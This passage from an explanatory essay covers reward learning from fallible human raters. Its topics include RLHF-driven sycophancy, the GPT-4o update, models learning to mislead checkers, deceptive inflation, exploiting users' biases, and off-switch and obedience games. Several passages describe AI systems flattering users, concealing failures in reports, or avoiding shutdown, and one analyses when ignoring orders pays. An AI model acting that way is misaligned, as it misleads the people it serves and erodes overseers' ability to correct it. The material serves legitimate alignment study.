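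If the errors are random slips, the manager can judge every file 16 times and average the results. This cuts the error's standard deviation to 0.25, and the top applicant's score then contains about 2.4 of value and 0.15 of error. But if the errors come from a blind spot, such as taking a fluent covering letter for a sign of competence, she will overrate the same files by the same amount each time, and the top applicant's error will still be 1.8 after 16 readings.

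In this example a wider search still helps, since the applicant chosen from 10,000 would be worth 2.7. But if errors are rare and large, a wider search can find a worse applicant. Suppose the manager judges 999 files in 1,000 perfectly and overrates the other one by 10. The applicant chosen from 100 is then worth about 2.3 on average, because only about one batch in ten contains an overrated file. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten overrated files, and the assistant picks the best of those ten applicants, who is worth about 1.5.

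RLHF limits the search by penalising a policy for moving away from the first-stage model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that whether this penalty works depends on how common extreme errors are. If they are very rare and unrelated to value, the best policy under the penalty gains true value, and can gain any amount of it. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are less rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score while having hardly more true value than the first-stage model.

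### How training enlarges a small tilt

The most studied blind spot of this kind is a preference for being agreed with. A model is sycophantic if it endorses what a user says when it should correct her. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes a model more sycophantic.

Ideal training, as before, weights each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is its score and λ is the weight on the penalty. Let p be the share of answers that agree with a user's false claim before training. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/λ) among those answers, m₀ the average among answers that correct her, and Z the average over all answers. Then

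change in the share that agree = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 above every correction. Training raises the share of agreeing answers to 40% with λ at 0.5, and to 97% with λ at 0.1. If the model never agrees with false claims, training has no agreement to amplify, and if the reward model scores corrections higher, training reduces agreement. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, the direction of the change depends on the bias in the comparison data, so the result does not mean that this kind of training always makes models more sycophantic.

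A reward model that favours corrections on average may still be unsafe. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and one in ten is charming enough to score 3. Agreeing answers then average 0.3. With λ at 10, training slightly reduces their share from the initial 20%. With λ at 1 the share rises to 31%, and with λ at 0.5 it rises to 79%. Lowering λ strengthens the optimisation, which gives more weight to the few highest-scoring answers.

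Shapira and colleagues also measured the bias towards agreement in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own, and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had another model write many answers and kept the one with the highest score. This selection increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. The 30 to 40% figure describes how reward models score answers written to order, so it doesn't measure how often users receive sycophantic ones.

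They conjecture that the tilt is strongest when the person who writes a question also grades the answers, because she may believe the misconception in her question. They have not tested this, but it would matter a great deal for a single teacher like the manager, who both asks for the shortlists and marks them.

### Do people really prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset on 23 features. They then estimated how much each feature affected which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful answers.

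They also collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that corrected the user with persuasive answers that agreed with her. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored agreement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer corrections that explained the mistake, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

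Each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so these figures show what an extensive search can produce, which is worse than what users ordinarily see. The 95% may also partly reflect a preference for more detailed answers, since the bare corrections contained no details. Optimising against the reward model made Claude repeat users' mistakes less often when the researchers picked the best of up to 32 answers, but more often during reinforcement learning.

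Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker preference for agreement than the usual explanation of sycophancy suggests. They counted how often the answer people preferred was more agreeable than the alternative, and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the dataset Sharma and colleagues used. It was 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But on mistaken claims about morals and personal relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

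Training can still turn a weak preference in the data into a strong tendency. When two answers in Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, which implies a score gap of 0.36. If a reward model added that much to the score for agreement, whether or not the user was right, the formula above, with λ at 0.1, would raise agreement with false claims from 20% to 90%. Even the tiny preference in Community Alignment would raise it to 40%. This calculation is pessimistic, because a good reward model should learn that people like agreement mainly when they are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the datasets but did not train models on them, so their results do not show how much of that distinction survives training.

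They also tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to invite undue agreement. The models' rates of undue agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so some developers have nearly eliminated the behaviour on this test. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before her message raised the rate for every model, by 7 points on average and 21 at most. The users were synthetic, but the result suggests that an assistant that builds a detailed profile of one teacher may become more likely to agree with her unduly.

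Some sycophancy comes from other parts of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, from the base model through fine-tuning to release. Every base model shifted towards a wrong answer when the prompt attributed it to someone, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. Base models seldom gave up a correct answer because a user merely objected, but every later version did so more often than its base. Some of those later versions had been fine-tuned only to imitate written answers, so optimising for a high score cannot be the sole cause.

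### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, but began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

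OpenAI's checks before release had the same blind spot as the training. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' verdict. A trial that relies on users' approval will probably miss a fault that users approve of. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

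It is unclear how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI combined several changes in one update and called its explanation an early assessment. Still, the episode shows that a large company with many kinds of reward signal can accidentally shift the balance between them and not find out until after release.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

A teacher who knows about sycophancy can look out for it, but she will find it harder to notice that a model has got better at making wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program. People had 3 minutes to check each answer or 10 minutes to check each program, and earned more for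 correct verdicts.

| What the training rewarded | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | Wrong outputs people accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, scored by a model of untimed human verdicts | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, scored by a model of Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs that passed the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

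The models hardly became more accurate in any of the three cases. When the reward came from untimed verdicts, people ended up misjudging 58.5% of the outputs, which is worse than chance. They were not putting in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the training and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their programs were harder to read, so the checkers relied on a few tests they wrote themselves, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. In one example, checkers accepted a program that passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58% but failed the first test a checker wrote.

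Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with actual correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the faults in the reward caused these problems, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But both models were small and are now old, the people checking the answers had little time, and at least one developer, OpenAI, also rewards correct answers. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often today's models mislead people.

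### A teacher who sees only part of the work

Wen and colleagues' checkers could see the whole answer, but a teacher often sees less. In the backflip team's grasping experiment, for example, the evaluators could not tell that the robot's hand was in front of the object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a learner treats such a teacher's judgements as if she had seen everything.

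Let J be the average real value of what a policy does, and J_obs the average value the teacher believes it has, judging from what she sees. If E⁺ is the average amount by which she overrates it and E⁻ the average amount by which she underrates it, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Training on the teacher's judgements maximises J_obs. Suppose it produces a policy that looks better to her than the best policy but is actually worse. This policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so she must overrate it more (higher E⁺) or underrate it less (lower E⁻). Lang and colleagues call the increase in overrating *deceptive inflation*, and they call reducing her underrating while lowering real value *overjustification*. They prove that such a policy must show at least one of the two.

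Suppose the manager sees only the assistant's weekly report. If the assistant works efficiently and reports briefly, the result is worth 5 to her, but she suspects that it cut corners and gives it 4. If it leaves reference checks that went badly out of the report, the result is worth 3, but she gives it 6. If it documents every step, it has less time to look for applicants, so the result is worth 4.5, and she gives it 4.5. Training on her ratings would favour concealment most, then excessive documentation, then efficient work, which is the reverse of their true order.

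The theorem describes what must be wrong when training fails, but not how often it fails. The same policy can be best by both measures, for instance if the report omits nothing that matters. Showing the manager more would help with concealment, but excessive documentation also shows her more, so she would have to make clear when she has seen enough.

### Knowing her weaknesses

A learner that knew the manager's blind spots could correct for them, so some methods try to infer biases along with values. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that this knowledge is dangerous. An AI that knows what a person values has to offer her some of it to get what it wants from her, but if it also knows her weaknesses, it can exploit them and give her nothing.

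They illustrate this with a simulated system that recommends one video a day, chosen from 1,000, and earns a reward if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to her preferences, such as its genre, and five that play on her irrationality, such as cliff-hangers. Let D be the distance between the video and her preferences, and W the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. Then

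probability that she watches to the end = exp(−D² − W²)

value to her of watching = 10 − 100D².

The value of a video to her is measured relative to whatever else she could have been doing, which is set at zero. A video with D² = 0.05 and W² = 0.7 is worth 5 to her, and she watches it to the end 47% of the time. Another, with D² and W² both at 0.13, is worth −3, but she finishes it 77% of the time. A system optimised for getting her to finish videos picks the second.

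Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results for 150 simulated users. A system given both the users' preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish 77% of its videos, and left them with an average value of about −2.4. A system that chose the video closest to their preferences got them to finish about 46%, with an average value of about +3. Of two other systems that optimised for completed views, one started with only the users' preferences. It did the least harm at first and got worse as it learned their weaknesses. The other started with only their weaknesses, and did the most harm at first but improved as it learned their preferences.

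Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn values directly instead of learning biases and working back to the values. In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (2022), Armstrong extends this conclusion to AIs at every level of power and alignment. One toy model is weak evidence for such a general claim. Gorman and Armstrong assumed that the tricks have no value to the user. They also chose by hand the point at which watching becomes a waste of her time, and that choice affects whether the average comes out negative.

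The advice is also hard to follow. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a system needs some account of a person's biases to learn her values from her behaviour. Even a system that began with no information about the user learned to exploit her just from which videos she finished. In this model, withholding information about her biases only delays the harm, while giving the system the right goal prevents it. The delay might still be useful if developers used it to finish teaching the system what she values. Her preferences stay fixed throughout, so an AI that could also change them would have another way to raise its score.

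### What limits the damage

Developers can limit optimisation by making the penalty heavier, stopping the training early or choosing among fewer answers, but this gives up some of what the teacher wants as well as reducing the effect of her errors. In the example with normally distributed errors, taking the best of 10 applicants instead of 100 cuts the average error from 1.8 to 1.1 and the average value by the same amount.

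Shapira and colleagues propose a more selective limit, which subtracts

λ × ln(m₁ / m₀)

from the score of every answer that agrees with a false claim, whenever this number is positive. In the example where agreement earned an extra 0.5, the penalty is exactly 0.5. They prove that this keeps agreement at its level before training while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. It leaves any sycophancy the model already had, and they have not yet tried it in training. It also requires a detector that can tell agreement from neutrality, and some way of knowing which claims are false. A model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes instead. For the manager's covering letters, somebody would first have to notice that fluency was misleading her.

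Better-informed raters are another remedy. Sharma and colleagues did not let their crowd-workers look anything up, and people with sources and more time should catch more errors. But more time may not be enough. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the people who gave the untimed verdicts were told to do their best, and training on those verdicts still made wrong answers more convincing to the people who checked them. Adding raters does not help with a fault they all share, such as treating a fluent letter as evidence of competence.

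Developers can also replace the human judge with a language model that follows written criteria, but the criteria can have blind spots too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers trained a small model on rubrics for 20 such values, and on opposite rubrics for comparison. After 1,000 steps, training on the rubrics that emphasised the values produced undue agreement 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their opposites, and the gap grew throughout training. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased undue agreement and others reduced it.

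When a machine can check the answer, no rater needs to approve it. Wen and colleagues' control experiment shows how much this can help, but their programming task shows how it can fail. An automatic check rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. The check was accurate for those two tests, but they covered too little of what makes a program correct.

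Hiring has few good checks. The firm could score the assistant by how many of its recruits stay for at least a year, which doesn't depend on the manager's opinion of covering letters. But the firm would learn nothing about the people she turned away, and an assistant optimised for this score might favour applicants who stay because nobody else will hire them.

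## When to ask, when to defer, and which teacher to ask

The assistant can ask the manager about a decision and wait for her answer instead of acting on its own scores. But asking takes up her time, and she may answer wrongly, so the assistant needs a way to tell when asking is worthwhile. If several people could answer, it also has to choose whom to ask.

### Assistance games

Researchers usually study this problem with an assistance game, a model in which a person and an AI receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function and the AI has to learn it from her. Rohin Shah's newsletter summary of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* describes two differences from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The person knows that the AI is learning, so she can teach it. For example, a manager might mark an unusual pair of files because her answer would settle a question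 that a hundred ordinary pairs would leave open. The AI also acts while it learns, so it has to weigh learning more against doing the task.

Russell, who co-wrote the 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, wants AI systems in general to work this way. He proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate evidence about them. He argues that such a machine will ask questions and accept correction because both help it do what people want.

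Quanta Magazine illustrates the argument with a robot, Robbie, that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, so booking it looks better than doing nothing, which is worth 0. If every value in the range is equally likely, asking her first is better still. There is a 60% chance that she wants the room, and it is worth 30 on average if she does. If she doesn't, she turns it down and the value is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

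### What her approval is worth

Unlike Harriet, the manager does not know their own preferences perfectly. Suppose the assistant could immediately offer an applicant a job. It estimates a 60% chance that the offer would be worth +10 to the manager and a 40% chance that it would be worth −20.

| What the assistant does | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the offer | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
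| Does nothing | | 0 |
| Asks someone who is always right | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |
| Asks someone who errs 20% of the time either way | 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 | 3.2 |
| Asks someone who approves 80% of good offers and 80% of bad ones | 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.4 × 20 | −1.6 |

The last two people approve the same number of good offers, but the last person's approval doesn't depend on whether an offer is good, so asking her is worse than doing nothing. If a person approves a share g of good offers and a share h of bad ones, asking her is worth 6g − 8h. A manager who approves 80% of the good offers is therefore worth asking only if she approves fewer than 60% of the bad ones.

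*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved general versions of these results. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. Acting at once stands for any way of escaping her oversight, such as disabling the switch. If she always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If her decision is random and unrelated to the action's value, waiting is never strictly better.

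Whether to ask a fallible person also depends on how sure the AI already is. Suppose the assistant raises its estimate that the offer is good from 60% to 90%. Making the offer is then worth 9 − 2 = 7. Asking someone who errs 20% of the time is worth 7.2 − 0.4 = 6.8, so the assistant no longer asks her, although she is as reliable as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear idea of what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

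They also derived a formula for this trade-off. Suppose the robot's estimate of the action's value has a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from waiting, compared with the best the robot could do without her, is

Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with the action's value, and C is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done. For a noisily rational person with b = 1 and an action with an average value of 1, Δ is 0.178 − 0.303 = −0.125 if σ is 1, so the robot acts without waiting. If σ is 3, Δ is 0.991 − 0.387 = 0.604, so it waits. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the robot estimates the person's values from what she communicates. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only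 if it is uncertain.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at picking a good action to propose, and the second effect grew with the number of available actions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game ends after one decision, and the robot can learn only from the person's response. Both simplifications favour deference. They acknowledge that a robot with other ways to learn might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself. Shah thinks this would not obviously be bad, since the robot might do nothing until it had worked out why the person wanted it off. That is reassuring only if the robot draws the right conclusion from what it observes.

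The toddler example also shows that one rule for obeying shutdown requests won't suit every situation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the goal relative to particular circumstances. It also drops an earlier requirement that an AI should never cause people to request a shutdown, because encouraging such a request might be good if the AI's actions would lead to catastrophe.

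### Orders that are better ignored

In the off-switch game, the person gets one chance to say no. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a long series of orders and learns from them what the person values. At each step she orders an action, and the robot can obey or do something else. They measure the benefit of independence as the extra reward the robot earns compared with following her order.

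Suppose the manager tells the assistant whom to shortlist, and she picks the right applicant 80% of the time. If each right decision scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0, an assistant that always obeys averages 0.8 per decision. An assistant that had learned her values exactly would average 1, because it would disobey her in the 20% of cases where she picks the wrong applicant.

Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot maximizes the average of the reward functions it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. If its model of the person giving orders is correct, this robot gets at least as much reward on average as one that always obeys. It obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by ignoring some orders. But it also takes longer to learn which ones to ignore, because her orders are noisier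 evidence of what she values.

A robot that has seen only a few of its teacher's orders should probably obey her. The best robot may not, because its initial beliefs can outweigh her first order. Milli and colleagues compared it with a simpler robot, which adopts whichever reward function makes the orders so far most probable. The simpler robot follows her first order as long as that order would be the best choice under some reward function it considers possible. Misjudging her reliability doesn't change its actions, since this only rescales its estimates. The same mistake can change what the best robot does, because that robot uses her reliability to decide how far her orders should outweigh its initial beliefs.

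### When the assistant is missing something

Suppose the assistant knows about applicants' experience but not their references. The manager values A at 3 for experience and 5 for references, a total of 8, and B at 5 for experience and 1 for references, a total of 6. She orders the assistant to shortlist A. The assistant sees that B has more experience, assumes her order was a mistake and shortlists B. Obeying her would have been better, even though she sometimes makes mistakes.

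Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions at each step. A robot that did not know about some of the features the person cared about disobeyed more often than it should have, and could earn less reward than one that always obeyed. A robot that considered irrelevant features as well as the right ones obeyed more often than necessary, because the extra features gave it more ways to explain a puzzling order. It still earned more reward than the robot that always obeyed, and it eventually learned to ignore the irrelevant features. Designers who are unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

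Some orders look wrong to an assistant whatever weights it gives the features it knows about. Suppose three applicants score −1, 0 and 1 on experience, and the same on qualifications. If the assistant assumes that an applicant's value is a weighted sum of these scores, no weights rank the middle applicant above both of the others. The manager may still want him because the most experienced applicant would get bored and leave within months, but the assistant would overrule her the first time she asked for him.

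Milli and colleagues used this to detect missing features. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the simpler robot would have followed that order if it had seen no others. If the robot's model includes the right features, nearly all the orders should pass. If too many fail, the robot treats its model as wrong and obeys from then on. In simulations, this check raised the robot's reward when its model was missing features and did not lower it in the long run when the model was complete.

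The check would not catch the manager's prejudice against an applicant's accent, because some reward function could explain each of her prejudiced orders.

### An AI that stops listening

A missing feature makes a robot too disobedient. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that other errors can remove its reason to accept even a shutdown command. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games.)

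In Carey's example, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person values. She knows which, but the AI does not. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error that makes the AI count the −50 as +54. The faulty AI then thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so nothing she tells it about her values can change its decision.

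The sign error coincides with the bad outcome in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the person would do better not to use the AI. Adding an ordinary shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI still assigns a higher expected value to carrying on. It is uncertain about what she values, as Russell recommends, but every possibility it considers favours the same action.

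Carey then supposes that the programmers make the AI shut down whenever it receives the shutdown command, whatever it expects to gain by carrying on. The person can order the safe action and then shut the AI down if it disobeys. The payoff is 1 when the AI works and 0 when it doesn't, which averages 0.9. But if the faulty AI can avoid the situation in which the command works, it will, and the result is again a loss of 50.

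Rewarding the AI for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large, the AI shuts down even when it works properly, and the person gains nothing. The designers could instead match the reward it would expect from carrying on. That works if avoiding the shutdown command leaves the AI worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit, such as spare parts taken from the button. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly, in a system that has no incentive to disable it even when other parts contain errors. He thinks this is feasible within an assistance game but does not show how to build it.

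Milli and colleagues' check doesn't solve the problem either. Carey describes an AI that mistakes two different actions, one good and one bad, for the same action. During the trial period, the person keeps choosing the good one, but the AI records only that she chose "the action", so its predictions look perfect. After the trial period, it carries out the bad one every time.

*Human Control* (2023) later gave four conditions that together guarantee that an AI in an assistance game responds properly to shutdown requests. The AI must know the person's values and everything she has observed, and it must be able to shut down. The person must never request a shutdown when carrying on would be better. An AI that met these conditions would hardly need the request, because it could work out for itself that it should stop. The guarantee therefore offers little protection in the cases Carey is worried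 about, where the AI is wrong about the person's values.

### Can uncertainty keep an AI correctable?

Yudkowsky raises a related objection, the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that is uncertain about someone's values has a reason to learn about them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no more reason to defer than an AI that started with a fixed goal.

Shah replies that this is a problem only if the AI has learned the wrong thing. An AI that began with reasonable beliefs would by then know that people want to be happy and don't want to be killed, so acting on its conclusions should turn out well. He makes the same reply to Carey.

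The reply is correct, but an assistant that learns from a biased teacher will often have learned the wrong thing. Suppose it is 90% sure that the job offer is a good one because it misread the manager's record, and the evidence supports only 60%. This error leads it to make the offer, which it thinks is worth 7, instead of asking her, which it thinks is worth 6.8. At 60%, the offer is worth −2 and asking her is worth 3.2.

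According to Shah, Russell proposes that an AI should never assign zero probability to any hypothesis about people's values. It could start with simple hypotheses and add more complicated ones when the simple ones explain the evidence badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle, but he doubts that the computation is feasible and doesn't see how it would handle values that change.

Russell's answer suits Carey's example, where the AI never considers the true reward function, but it helps less with the manager's prejudice. The assistant did consider that she might value A above B, but its wrong explanation fits her choices perfectly, so nothing prompts it to look further. It would also have to consider other ways in which she might err, and it cannot tell these apart from her behaviour alone.

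The approach also depends on getting many parts right at once, even with one person and one robot. The AI needs a good model of the person's mistakes and beliefs. It also has to identify that person within its own model of the world, and its designers may not know in advance how that model will be organised. For example, if an assistant treats "whoever types into the manager's account" as the person it serves, its predictions will be fine until the manager's deputy starts using the account. It will then combine two people's preferences as if they belonged to one person.

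Alternatively, the AI could predict how highly the person would rate each action if she thought about it at length, and take the action with the highest predicted rating. It would not need to infer her values or plan years ahead to satisfy them, so a prediction error would be less likely to produce a plan that works against her. But the AI would still copy any blind spot that remained after she had thought at length. It would also tend to pick actions whose ratings it had overestimated.

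Shah agrees that building a fully correct model of how people's values produce their behaviour sounds extremely hard. He suggests the model may not have to be fully correct, because an uncertain AI lets people shut it down and fix the model's mistakes as they appear. He isn't sure this is enough. It would work for mistakes where the AI still accepts correction, but not for the kind in Carey's example.

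### Asking the less reliable colleague

So far the assistant has had only the manager to ask. Suppose it can also ask two of her colleagues, who want the same kind of recruit as she does, and the three differ only in how often they make mistakes. Training usually ignores such differences. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that three well-known language-model projects treated all their feedback as if it came from one person, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23 to 37% of the time.

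It seems obvious that the assistant should ask whoever is most reliable. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that this is often wrong. They propose asking the teacher whose answer is expected to leave the learner with the smallest error:

best b = the b that minimises the expected error after an answer from a teacher with reliability b.

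To calculate this, the learner takes each reward function it thinks possible and works out how likely the teacher would be to give each answer if that function were the true one. For each answer, it updates its beliefs as if it had heard that answer and measures how far the updated beliefs are from that reward function. It then averages these distances over all the reward functions and answers.

Suppose one colleague is careful, with b = 4, and the other is careless, with b = 1. The table shows how much one answer from each would reduce the learner's uncertainty (measured as variance) about the gap between applicants A and B. The learner starts with even odds in both rows.

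| What the learner is unsure about | Careful colleague | Careless colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Whether A is better by 1 or worse by 1 | 93% | 21% |
| Whether A is better by 1 or better by 4 | 1% | 13% |

The careful colleague is much better at showing which applicant is stronger. But once the learner knows that A is stronger, it can already predict her answer, because she picks A at least 98% of the time whether the gap is 1 or 4. The learner can still estimate the size of the gap from the careless colleague's mistakes, as it could from the manager's when she was noisily rational.

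Barnett and colleagues tested the rule by simulating restaurant recommendations. A learner had to learn how much people cared about cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. For each question, it could ask any of 21 teachers, with values of b evenly spaced from 0 to 4, to choose between two randomly generated restaurants. In 100 runs of 100 questions, each run with different true preferences, the rule gave more accurate results than always asking the most reliable teacher, picking teachers at random, or always asking the one with b = 1. Under the rule, the learner asked reliable teachers at first and less reliable ones as it became more confident.

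They also proved that the learner's beliefs converge on the true reward function if it asks enough random questions and every teacher's b is positive and finite. The proof and the experiment both assume that the learner knows each teacher's b and that all errors are random. The first assumption matters most when the learner uses mistakes to measure a gap, because a wrong b rescales the gap. The second matters because a colleague who often disagrees with the others might be prejudiced rather than careless. The assistant could then learn nothing about the size of the gap from her errors, yet the rule might send it to her more often.

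### Deciding when to ask as well

Barnett and colleagues' learner does nothing but ask questions. A working assistant also has to shortlist people, and time spent asking is time not spent on that. Freedman and colleagues model the choice as a *hidden utility bandit*, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". Each arm of the machine produces items, such as apples and bananas, with fixed but unknown probabilities. At each step, the system does one of two things:

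- **Pull an arm.** It sees which item comes out and receives the item's value, but is not told what that value is.
- **Ask a teacher.** It pays the teacher's fee and learns which of two randomly chosen items she prefers. All the teachers share the same values but have different fees and different values of b.

The system tries to collect as much value as possible, with later value counting for slightly less. If apples are worth 8 and bananas 2, it might pull each arm once, use one step to ask an expert which fruit is better, and pull the apple arm from then on.

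Their *active teacher selection* algorithm keeps a probability for each candidate combination of item values and arm probabilities. Before each step, it simulates many futures in which it pulls various arms or questions various teachers and updates its probabilities based on the results. It estimates what happens after a simulation ends by assuming that it will keep pulling whichever arm then looks best. It then takes the step with the highest estimated total. Its choices approach the best possible ones as the amount of simulation grows without limit, but Freedman and colleagues have no guarantee for a limited amount.

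One test used an imaginary system that each day either recommends a conference to a student or asks a professor which of two types of paper is more relevant to her. In one version, papers on applications are worth 8, papers on benchmarks 5 and papers on theory 1. At one conference, 80% of papers are about applications and the rest about theory, so an average paper is worth 6.6. At another, 20% are about applications and the rest about benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applications were worth 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The order of the three types is the same in both cases, so to choose the better conference, the system has to estimate how much more papers on applications are worth than the others.

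Freedman and colleagues ran the algorithm 25 times on each of 20 such tasks, for 1,000 steps each time. They compared it with systems that explored at random for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then settled on one conference, much as RLHF usually collects feedback before training. All of these systems found the best conference, recommending it about twice as often as random recommendations would. Active selection earned the most reward and learned the values most accurately. It asked fewer questions at the start but kept asking occasionally. A version that could decide when to ask but not whom did much worse and usually failed to identify the best conference.

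The choice of professors helps to explain these results. One answers at random (b = 0), one nearly at random (b = 0.01) and one almost perfectly (b = 50). The second prefers an application paper to a theory paper only 52% of the time. Freedman and colleagues say that asking her is sometimes more informative than asking the best professor, because her mistakes reveal how large the difference in value is. This is true in principle, but it would take tens of thousands of her answers to tell whether applications were worth 6 or 8. The systems that settled on one conference also had to estimate the values from her answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence for avoiding useless teachers, but it provides little evidence about the benefits of asking careless ones.

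In a second experiment, the arms were two COVID-19 vaccines and no vaccine, and the teachers were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a laboratory test, with reliabilities of 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54. Active selection identified the better vaccine, but a system that chose among the three arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward. Freedman and colleagues attribute this to its avoiding the cost of tests. Most of that cost must have been lost reward, since a step spent testing gives up at least 5 on the reward scale, while the fee for the most expensive test is 0.31. Finding the better vaccine was a stated aim of the trial, but the reward included no separate credit for it.

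The teachers' reliabilities also have to come from somewhere. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving every teacher the same pair of items and calculating

b = ln(odds that she picks the better item) / gap between the items.

If one colleague picks the better applicant 90% of the time and another 75%, the natural logarithms of their odds of being right are 2.20 and 1.10. By this measure the first is twice as reliable, however large the gap in quality between the applicants. To calculate these rates, the assistant has to know which applicant is better. If it assumes the majority is right, and most of the firm shares the manager's dislike of applicant A's accent, the one fair-minded colleague will look like the least reliable judge.

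### Experts in different subjects

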